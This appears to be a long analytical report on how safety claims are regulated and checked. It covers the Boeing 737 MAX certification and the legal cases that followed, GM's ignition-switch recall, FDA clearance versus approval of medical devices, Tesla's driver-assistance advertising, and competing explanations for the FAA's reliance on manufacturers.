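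The board's argument is serious, because every crew would have had to follow the new procedure on every take-off to guard against something that had happened twice. Pilots' unions also disagreed with each other, and one considered the existing procedures effective. But the board was comparing two risks, and the inspector general found that it had not addressed all the investigators' concerns. The investigators thought the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgment and might not be conservative enough.

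The choice also depends on how long the permanent repair takes. Boeing and the FAA agreed in July 2024 on a schedule of more than three years, and the inspector general expected airlines to finish installing the software by mid-2028. Two activations occurred in the three years to January 2026. At that rate, one or two more would occur by mid-2028. However, two events are a weak basis for a forecast, and some aircraft will have the new software sooner.

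Until then, safety depends largely on pilots knowing what to do. Boeing sent crews a bulletin in February 2024, but a pilots' association told the auditors that some pilots might still be unaware of the problem. Simulators could not reproduce the device's effects or fill a cockpit with realistic smoke. In June 2025 the NTSB made an urgent recommendation about the device. The NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* addressed both the smoke and pilots' awareness of it.

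The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its policy but needed to do more, including watching the schedule closely. The FAA accepted the recommendations. It could also set a date to reconsider the take-off procedure if the software were late, since the board's decision made most sense if the wait was short.

### GM's ignition switch

Carmakers make the same kind of decision when they choose between a recall and a bulletin to dealers. General Motors (GM) was slow to recall small cars, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, whose ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes.

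GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate, and he reported to its board in May 2014. He found that engineers had known about the stalling since around the Cobalt's launch in 2004 but had classified it as a "customer convenience" issue, reasoning that a driver could still steer and brake without power assistance. Turning the key also disabled the airbags. GM had designed them to work that way, but the engineers who classified the problem did not make the connection.

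The classification affected what GM was willing to spend. In 2005 its engineers considered several repairs and closed the matter because none offered an "acceptable business case". Valukas concluded that cost would not have mattered if they had treated the stalling as a safety problem. In December 2005 GM instead sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings and offering an insert for the key. Dealers gave the insert only to customers who came in with a complaint, and GM later told NHTSA that 474 had received one. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars over the fault.

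The employee who drafted the bulletin avoided the word "stall" because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. GM later gave staff broader advice of this kind in a 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA made public in 2014. It listed 69 words and phrases to avoid in written reports. Some, such as "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque", would be out of place in any engineering report, but the list also included "safety" and "defect", for which the presentation suggested "does not perform to design". A company has a fair reason to discourage exaggeration, especially in documents that may end up in court. But "defect" is the ordinary word for a legal category, and staff who cannot write it will find it harder to argue that a defect exists. The presentation did not cause the original mistake, which GM's engineers had made several years earlier.

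They could have caught that mistake by listing everything that stops working when the key leaves the "run" position and showing the list to the people responsible for each system. In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a crash that had killed two teenagers linked the key's position to the airbags' failure to inflate, with much less information than GM had. His report cited GM's own bulletin. GM obtained the report that year, but its investigators did not follow it up.

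They also struggled to understand why newer cars had fewer airbag failures. In 2006 a GM engineer had approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so the records did not show the change. An expert working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt found the difference by taking old and new switches apart, which GM could have done years earlier. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

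In a consent order with NHTSA in May 2014, GM admitted that it had not reported the defect within the five working days the law allows. It paid a $35 million penalty, the maximum at the time. It also agreed to change how it reviews safety concerns and to take better account of what a defect might lead to.

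## What companies may say about safety, and to whom

GM discouraged its staff from writing "safety" and "defect" in internal reports, but companies use "safe" freely in public. US law applies different tests to such claims depending on the audience. Securities law covers what a company tells investors, fraud law covers what it tells a regulator, and labelling and advertising rules cover what it tells customers.

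| Audience | Example | What the accuser must show | Is intent to deceive necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Boeing's press release of November 2018 | A misleading statement or omission that a reasonable investor would consider important | No, under the provisions used against Boeing; carelessness is enough |
| The regulator | What Boeing employees told the FAA about MCAS | An agreement to obstruct the agency's work by deceit | Yes |
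| Buyers of medical devices | Calling a "cleared" device "approved" | Words that create an impression of official approval | No |
| Car buyers in California | Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Advertising that is untrue or misleading | No; it is enough that the company should have known |

### What Boeing told investors

On 27 November 2018, Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report on the Lion Air crash. Boeing issued a press release the same day, which World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018) reproduces. Boeing called safety a core value and assured passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

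Most of the release summarized the investigators' report, emphasizing maintenance and the pilots. Boeing pointed out that the crew on 28 October had turned off the electric trim and landed, and that the report did not state whether the crew of flight 610 had turned it off. The release mentioned "automatic nose down trim" but did not name MCAS, the software responsible for it.

Boeing knew more than it told the public. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, reports the later finding of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that earlier in November Boeing's Safety Review Board had decided repeated MCAS activations were an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. The board was concerned that pilots would have a heavy workload and perhaps little time to recover the aircraft. Engineers concluded in mid-November that Boeing should redesign the software.

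Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, learned of the board's decision around the time his communications staff began drafting the press release. Some early drafts mentioned a software update. By 20 November Boeing's share price had fallen more than 11 per cent, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending too much time "playing defense". He suggested removing the redesign from the draft. After Boeing published the final version, the shares rose 4.8 per cent.

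In September 2022 the SEC charged Boeing and Muilenburg under two provisions of the Securities Act that cover misleading statements in the sale of securities. Boeing had sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements. The SEC found that the omitted facts were material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered them important, and that Boeing had not taken reasonable care. It did not have to prove that anyone had lied. It could compare the public assurance with Boeing's own record of a safety issue, so it also did not have to work out how safe the MAX was.

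Boeing had a partial defence, because its engineers thought the fleet could keep flying while they redesigned MCAS, provided that pilots followed the existing emergency procedure. The FAA broadly agreed, although it wanted the redesign much sooner. Both the FAA and the NTSB had also received drafts of the release. But the view that the aircraft could stay in service until it was repaired was much weaker than the claim that it was as safe as any ever built. After publication, a senior NTSB official told Boeing that its choice of facts pushed readers towards the company's own conclusion. The SEC (2022) announced that Boeing and Muilenburg had settled without admitting or denying its findings, so no court weighed these arguments.

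The settlement also covered statements from April 2019, after the second crash, when Muilenburg said that "no surprise or gap" had slipped through the certification process. An internal review had found, as the inspector general later did, that the process complied with FAA rules. But it had also found no record of why Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and pilot training. Boeing's lawyers had also told Muilenburg about a chat message they had found, in which a company pilot wrote that he had misled regulators. A company's reassurance can therefore be misleading even when its claim of compliance is defensible.

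Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million. In March 2026 the SEC ordered the distribution of about $218 million from the resulting fund, according to *Defendant Name* in SEED, NYU's database of SEC enforcement cases. The money goes to investors, not to the families of those who died, because securities law protects people who buy securities.

Private lawsuits over the same subject continue. In May 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to review whether investors could sue Boeing as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026). Norwegian Air subsidiaries that bought the aircraft also accuse Boeing of overstating its safety to win their order, as Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports.

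### What Boeing told the FAA

The criminal case was about statements to a much smaller audience, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need. Two Boeing employees had told the group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed situation that airline pilots were unlikely to meet. The FAA provisionally agreed that a short computer course would be enough training and that the manuals could omit MCAS.

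Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds. One of the two employees, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the SEC, the two did not correct what they had told the FAA. They later reminded the agency to delete references to MCAS, on the grounds that the system operated far outside normal flight.

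The word "unknowingly" matters because fraud requires intent. If Forkner believed his original description when he gave it, it was a mistake. Prosecutors had to show that he deliberately let the FAA keep relying on it after he learned it was wrong.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, promising to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts described in the charge and accepted a $2.5 billion settlement, so no jury had to decide what its employees intended.

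A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. Prosecutors argued that he had misled the FAA and thereby defrauded the airlines that bought the MAX. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, and that the company and the government were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of all four wire fraud counts that went to trial.

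The acquittal is compatible with the SEC's findings six months later. To convict, jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner meant to deceive, while the SEC needed only to find that Boeing had been careless in what it told investors. Boeing's admission also could not prove what Forkner himself had known.

The gap between the two areas of law frustrated the victims' families. In *Opposed Motion by Naoise Connolly Ryan et al*, their lawyers, Burns and Cassell (2022), asked the criminal court to consider the SEC's orders because they described senior executives learning of the chat around January 2019, two months before the second crash. Prosecutors opposed the request, saying that the SEC settlement was not an admission and that its legal issues were "not relevant to the crime charged". That is a fair description of the law, but the families had a point about the facts, because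 what Boeing's executives knew, and when, bears on how far responsibility extended beyond two employees.

*United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Department of Justice's public record of the case, describes how the agreement with Boeing later broke down. In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December. In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked him to dismiss the charge.

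Under the new agreement, Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families and safety improvements, and it could choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company and leave it with no further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Forkner's acquittal made that risk credible, although prosecutors also had Boeing's admission from 2021. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal, while others fought it in court.

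O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said the deal failed to secure the "necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal, Insurance Journal reported. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It has since declined to rehear the case, Curley reported in May (*5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Neither Boeing nor Forkner has been convicted over what the FAA was told, but prosecutors may bring the charge against Boeing again if it breaches the 2025 agreement.

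### "Cleared" and "approved" medical devices

Customers seldom see the evidence behind a product, so they may have to rely on a word such as "approved". In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the riskiest new medical devices only after the manufacturer has provided reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Many other devices reach the market through a less demanding process called premarket notification, or 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and the FDA then clears it.

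A cleared device is legal to sell, but the manufacturer may not present it as officially approved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of equivalence does not "in any way denote official approval of the device". Any claim that gives the impression of official approval because the company went through premarket notification counts as misbranding. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, discusses FDA warning letters to companies that had called their devices approved. Companies that have only registered with the FDA and listed their products may not suggest official approval either.

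The FDA judges a company's words by the impression they create. It does not have to show that the device is dangerous or that the company meant to deceive anyone. The agency did review the product and allow its sale, but the Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) why the distinction still matters.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed the lead, the wire connecting the pacemaker to her heart, and sued its manufacturer, Medtronic. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as equivalent to older ones. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device overrode her claims under state law.

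All nine justices agreed that Lohr could sue over the design, because the FDA had determined so little about it. The agency had compared the lead with earlier products without requiring that particular design, and it had told Medtronic that the clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 hours on a notification like Medtronic's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law does block most such claims when a device has full approval. Whether an injured patient can sue can therefore depend on whether the device was approved or only cleared.

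Equivalence is a weaker finding than proof of safety because it depends on the older device. In 1982 that device could be one sold before 1976, when Congress began requiring federal review of devices, and nobody may ever have tested it thoroughly. Small differences can also add up over several generations. If each new model failed 10 per cent more often than the one before, a change too small for a comparison to detect, the eighth successor would fail more than twice as often as the original.

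There is still a good case for clearance. If thousands of patients have used the older device for years, regulators may learn more from its record than from a short trial of a new one. When the new device uses different technology, current rules also require data showing that it is as safe and effective as the old one. The term "cleared" is useful to a buyer who asks which older device the new one was found equivalent to.

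### Tesla's names for driver assistance

Because US carmakers certify their own cars, Tesla's descriptions of its driver-assistance system have no official approval behind them. California has nevertheless challenged them, through the state's power to license companies that make and sell cars. (California also restricts misleading statements by AI developers about catastrophic risk.)

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought accusations against Tesla in November 2023, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The dispute concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but drivers had to supervise the car at all times.

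Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported. The DMV's delay gives Tesla some grounds to complain of unfairness, but it doesn't show that the DMV found the names accurate.

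An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla, describes the judge's reasoning in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge asked what a reasonable person would understand, and considered the marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. The judge found that "Autopilot" was ambiguous but could lead someone to think the car did not need constant attention, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false". Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, and that the sentence about trips described a future goal. The judge rejected the second argument because the sentence was in the present tense.

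The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that customers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

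Customers who sue for money have a harder task than a licensing authority. Some California buyers are suing Tesla over its claim that its cars have had the hardware for full self-driving since October 2016. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because they had not shown that every buyer saw the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was true. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla began to drop the "Full Self-Driving" name that same month in Europe, where it needs regulators' approval for the system.

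### Checking a statement against the certificate

Readers can test many safety statements without access to a company's files.

1. Copy the exact words, and note the date and the intended audience. Set aside statements of values, such as "safety is our priority".
2. Find the official document and check that it covers the same model and version. The FAA publishes a data sheet for each type certificate. In the FDA's databases, numbers for cleared devices usually begin with K and those for full approvals with P. For a US car, there is only the manufacturer's own certification.
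3. Compare the company's claim with what the authority decided. "Meets the standard", "equivalent to an older product" and "safer than others" need different evidence.
4. Look for anything newer than the certificate, such as recalls, mandatory repairs or design changes.

A reader who applied these steps to Boeing's press release would have found a valid type certificate for the MAX at the second step. At the third, the reader would have learned that the certificate confirmed compliance with minimum standards and did not rank the MAX against other aircraft. The fourth would have led to the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November 2018, which Boeing cited by number in the release. That directive meant that the FAA had already found an unsafe condition. The reader could therefore have seen on the day of the release that Boeing was claiming more than the public record supported, but could not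 have known about the review board's decision.

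## How the failures have been analysed, and whether delegation caused them

Outsiders learned about the review board's decision in 2022, when the SEC published its findings about Boeing. Other inquiries into the 737 MAX had different powers and answered different questions. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about the cause, especially about how much the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees was to blame.

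### What each kind of inquiry can establish

| Inquiry | Main material | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Flight recorders, wreckage, maintenance and design records | What happened on the flight and what contributed to it | Covers certification only as far as it bears on the crash |
| Government audit | Agency files, interviews, samples of past decisions | Whether officials followed their procedures, and where the procedures have gaps | Can seldom show that a different procedure would have prevented the accident |
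| Legislative inquiry | Internal emails and reports, obtained by request or subpoena, and testimony | Who knew what, and when | Politicians and their staff choose what to emphasise |
| International technical review | Certification documents, briefings from engineers | Whether the evidence met the standard, and whether the standard was adequate | Needs the cooperation of the regulator and the manufacturer |
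| Criminal trial | Evidence that a court will admit | Whether a particular defendant broke a particular law | An acquittal says little about the cause of a crash |
| Academic study | Published records, interviews, comparisons between cases | Patterns that recur across industries and decades | Researchers rarely see confidential files |

The 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure produced the fullest record of what Boeing's staff knew. The committee received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and held two dozen official interviews. Emails written years before the crashes are good evidence because the people writing them weren't defending themselves to investigators. But the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific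 Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their objection is a reason to read the report's conclusions carefully, but it doesn't make the emails weaker evidence.

The main technical review is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group that the FAA set up that year. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the FAA's specialists had worked on certifying the MAX. The group met for four weeks in all and spent two weeks studying certification documents held by Boeing.

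### Conflict of interest

The House committee argued that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had an inherent conflict of interest, and it documented four cases in which they failed to represent the agency. In 2013, one of these employees agreed with the plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. Four of them knew Boeing had evidence that a test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

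In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activations and false angle-of-attack data. The company did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work, and also did not tell the FAA.

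A Boeing representative had also asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing employees with a duty to the FAA had therefore noticed both problems before it approved the design.

A conflict of interest would explain their silence. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. But other explanations are possible. The committee acknowledged that some of the four cases broke no FAA rule, and that Boeing did not have to share the simulator result. A representative who raised a concern and got an answer from colleagues may have thought the matter was closed.

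The committee also found a problem beyond delegation, which was that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of the FAA safety staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. The committee described the problem as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. If that is right, replacing Boeing's signatories with FAA staff would not be enough, because the same managers could overrule the new staff.

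### Faulty standards and assumptions

The NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on the rules and assumptions that everyone used. An FAA engineer making the finding on MCAS would have worked from the same guidance on pilots as a Boeing employee.

Manufacturers commonly took the three-second reaction time in that guidance and added one second for recognition. The review team found no studies that supported these figures. The three-second assumption dated back at least to a 1968 FAA circular, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. NASA researchers had since found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the abnormal event. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

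The rule for amended certificates also directed attention away from the angle-of-attack sensors, because it covers only changes and what they affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. An engineer could therefore follow the rule carefully without considering the most important connection, which was the sensors' effect on MCAS. The review team recommended that the FAA also examine the "areas affecting a change".

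Other problems depended more on judgment. Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in the wider operational envelope as hazardous, which limited it to about once in 10 million hours. The safety assessment assumed that the aircraft would be there only one-thousandth of the time, so MCAS could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). The review team objected that this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. A more sceptical signatory might have raised the same objection at the time.

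Boeing also never identified MCAS as subject to the newer rule on how crews use equipment, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it. The FAA could have demanded those tests under an existing rule. Other rules, though, were out of date. In 2001, an advisory group finished its proposals for updating the main rule on system failures, but the FAA did not adopt its revision until 2024.

Faulty standards explain how Boeing and the FAA could follow the process and still approve a dangerous design, but they don't explain as well why Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds when its own test pilot had needed more than ten. The review team concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved, but that in this case the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

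### A knowledge gap

Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argued a decade before the crashes that regulators of complex technology can never know enough to judge it for themselves. His example is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. Even this simple-looking test requires engineers to decide first which part of the engine is most vulnerable, which depends on the shape of the blades and the birds' size and speed. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots, but critics wanted 250, the maximum allowed at low altitude. The agency replied that a faster bird could do less damage because each blade would cut a smaller slice of it, but the pilots' association doubted this.

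No rulebook can settle all such questions in advance, so engineers use tacit knowledge, which they acquire by working with a technology and cannot fully write down. The people with the most tacit knowledge of an aircraft usually work for its manufacturer. In Downer's view, the FAA therefore cannot answer the technical questions itself, so it assesses whether the people who build the aircraft are competent and trustworthy, and relies on their judgment of the design.

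If he is right, hiring more officials would help only a little, because they would lack daily contact with the design and the knowledge of those who came from industry would gradually go out of date. The theory also predicts that the FAA will delegate more of the work on technologies it understands less well, and an internal review in 1989 found that pattern. Branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while those covering less innovative fields such as aircraft structures delegated the smallest share. The agency had delegated almost all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough.

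The theory explains why the FAA relied on Boeing for an automated flight-control function, but it does not fully explain the MCAS failure. Boeing's representatives recognised the danger of relying on a single sensor, as the theory predicts insiders would, but they could have explained it to an outsider in a sentence. The ten-second simulator result was equally easy to communicate. An FAA engineer would have needed tacit knowledge to predict how the aircraft would handle near a stall, but could have seen without it that the pilot's response took longer than the assumed four seconds.

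### Drift and loss of control

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the cause of another disaster in ordinary working habits. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they had more reason to treat the damage as acceptable, and they recorded their reasoning through the official process. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without deliberate wrongdoing, because people gradually redefine what counts as normal and each step looks reasonable to them.

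Vaughan's idea fits parts of the MAX story. MCAS extended a speed trim system that had flown safely for about 200 million hours, so the change seemed small. The House committee also found steady pressure on costs and schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics. But the engineers on the Challenger programme had seen physical damage after real flights, whereas MCAS had never been used on airline flights before the MAX entered service in 2017. The idea fits the MD-11 engine mount better, because Boeing received repeated reports of broken bearings and continued to treat them as tolerable.

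Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, observes that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst maps the system's controllers, from software and pilots up to managers and regulators, what each one controls, and what information it receives. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm if a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

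For MCAS, that list would almost immediately include "nose down when the aircraft is not near a stall", before anyone estimated how often a sensor fails. The next step would be to ask what could make the software act as if a stall were near, and a false sensor reading is an obvious answer. The same questions apply to the regulator. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found, so the description of MCAS in those plans no longer matched the version FAA staff were supervising.

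The method would have directed engineers to the connections between systems, where the conventional assessment was weakest. However, it is easy to apply successfully after an accident, and almost any failure can be described as a loss of control. It also leaves open who should do the analysis, since either a Boeing team or an FAA team could use it, and both would still need complete information about the design.

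### Would fully informed FAA engineers have acted differently?

The argument over delegation is older than the ODA. In 1973, Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB replied that the known problems were mostly isolated and came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself.

In January 2020, after the MAX crashes, the five-member Special Committee took a similar view, calling delegation an appropriate tool and the certification system effective. It rejected the label "self-certification" and warned against dismantling a system that had helped make flying so safe. Eight months later, the House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight.

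Although the two bodies reached different conclusions, both found outdated assumptions about pilots, poor communication and too little attention to how systems interact. The House committee argued that if an aircraft model could crash twice in five months while complying with the rules, the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed".

The Special Committee and the House committee differ over whether FAA engineers would have acted differently if they had known everything Boeing knew. The Special Committee emphasised that the FAA had kept the approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. FAA pilots had tested MCAS in flight, and FAA inspectors had shared Boeing's view that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser. On this account, the FAA examined MCAS and made the same mistake as Boeing, so it mattered little which of them signed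 the approval. The House committee argued that the FAA had examined an incomplete description of MCAS, because Boeing and its representatives had not passed on the facts that would have raised doubts.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review answered this question most directly. Its members believed that fully informed FAA technical staff would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, a use the regulations had not anticipated. The members thought the paper would then probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. Both steps together are less likely than either alone. If the first had a 70 per cent chance, and the second had a 70 per cent chance once the first had happened, the chance of both would be 49 per cent.

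The team also found that Boeing had given the FAA its hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and only in summary. Important assumptions remained in the company's internal documents. According to the team, FAA engineers would not have learned from Boeing's submissions how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

Some evidence suggests that better information would not have been enough. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct MCAS. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, relying on its own warning to pilots. But grounding a fleet is a drastic step that officials may hesitate to take even when they understand the danger, and asking for a second sensor during development would have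 been far easier.

On balance, the House committee has the better case on this point. To question MCAS, the agency needed to see the ten-second result, the 2.5-degree limit and the single sensor together; it did not need a new theory of pilot behaviour. Even so, abolishing delegation might not have prevented the crashes. Without representatives, the same facts might have stayed with Boeing's ordinary engineers, who had no duty to the FAA. The agency would also have needed its own engineers to examine MCAS closely, and the technical review found that the office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, some with limited experience of key parts of the project.

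### The 787 battery fires

Boeing's earlier battery failures on the 787 partly test that conclusion, because the FAA knew from the start that the technology was unusual. The 787 was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries for its main and auxiliary power systems. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways crew made an emergency landing in Japan after another battery failed. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than three months.

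Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries emitted smoke before the fleet reached 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about one in 20,000.

The NTSB concluded in 2014 that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire. The cell overheated and made the neighbouring cells overheat too. Boeing had tested the effects of a short circuit by driving a nail into a cell. The cell smoked but did not burn, and the failure did not spread, so Boeing assumed that only overcharging could cause a fire. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

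Boeing's ODA took part in the 787 programme, as the Special Committee notes, but concealment by its members does not explain the failure. The FAA recognised that its ordinary rules did not cover the type of battery used in the 787, and in 2007 it issued special conditions requiring a design that prevented uncontrolled rises in temperature. The wording was adequate, but the agency accepted weak evidence that the battery complied. When an industry committee published a more demanding test standard in 2008, the FAA did not require Boeing to meet it.

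The case therefore weakens the assumption that an issue paper would have been enough to expose the danger of MCAS. The FAA had already focused on the 787's batteries through special conditions, and its engineers still accepted the wrong assumption. Downer's explanation fits better, except that he expects the manufacturer's engineers to know what the regulator cannot, and Boeing had also misjudged the battery. Independent experts can narrow some of these gaps in knowledge. Specialists outside aviation knew more about how lithium-ion cells fail, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early when a manufacturer introduces new technology.

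Boeing's repair depended less on predicting the failure correctly. The company added insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so the aircraft should survive if a cell still fails.

### The safety record as evidence for delegation

Defenders of delegation point out that flying became very safe while the FAA relied on it. The Special Committee reported that US airlines' fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Critics of delegation have to account for how few people died under a system that delegated most findings to manufacturers.

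The choice of years makes the improvement look larger. The 1996 fiscal year included two of the worst US airline accidents of the decade, the ValuJet crash in Florida and the explosion of TWA Flight 800, which together killed 340 people. The 2019 fiscal year ran from October 2018 to September 2019 and included both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people on aircraft that the FAA had certified. The 2019 rate of 0.6 excludes those crashes because the airlines were foreign.

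Accident rates also reflect much more than certification. Downer cites GAO figures for 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified. Design or system failures caused 12.5 per cent of them, and human error caused 71.7 per cent. If those shares are roughly right, better training, air traffic control and maintenance could greatly reduce deaths even if certification became somewhat worse. But the shares are uncertain, because investigators may attribute an accident to human error when a confusing design led the crew into that error.

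US flight data contained no warning of the MAX's fault either. Analysts who searched the data after the crashes found no case of runaway trim on a MAX.

No study compares similar aircraft certified with and without delegation, which researchers would need to isolate its effect. No modern period without delegation can serve as a baseline, and the delegated share has stayed high for decades while accident rates changed for other reasons. No government would randomly assign new airliners to different kinds of approval, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, and there are too few new airliners for such an experiment to work.

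Comparing Boeing with Airbus does not show whether delegation caused the failures. The European system also relies on the manufacturer's employees, and the US and European authorities use similar standards and validate each other's certificates. An airliner sold on both sides of the Atlantic has therefore been through both systems, and GAO could not tell which system was safer.

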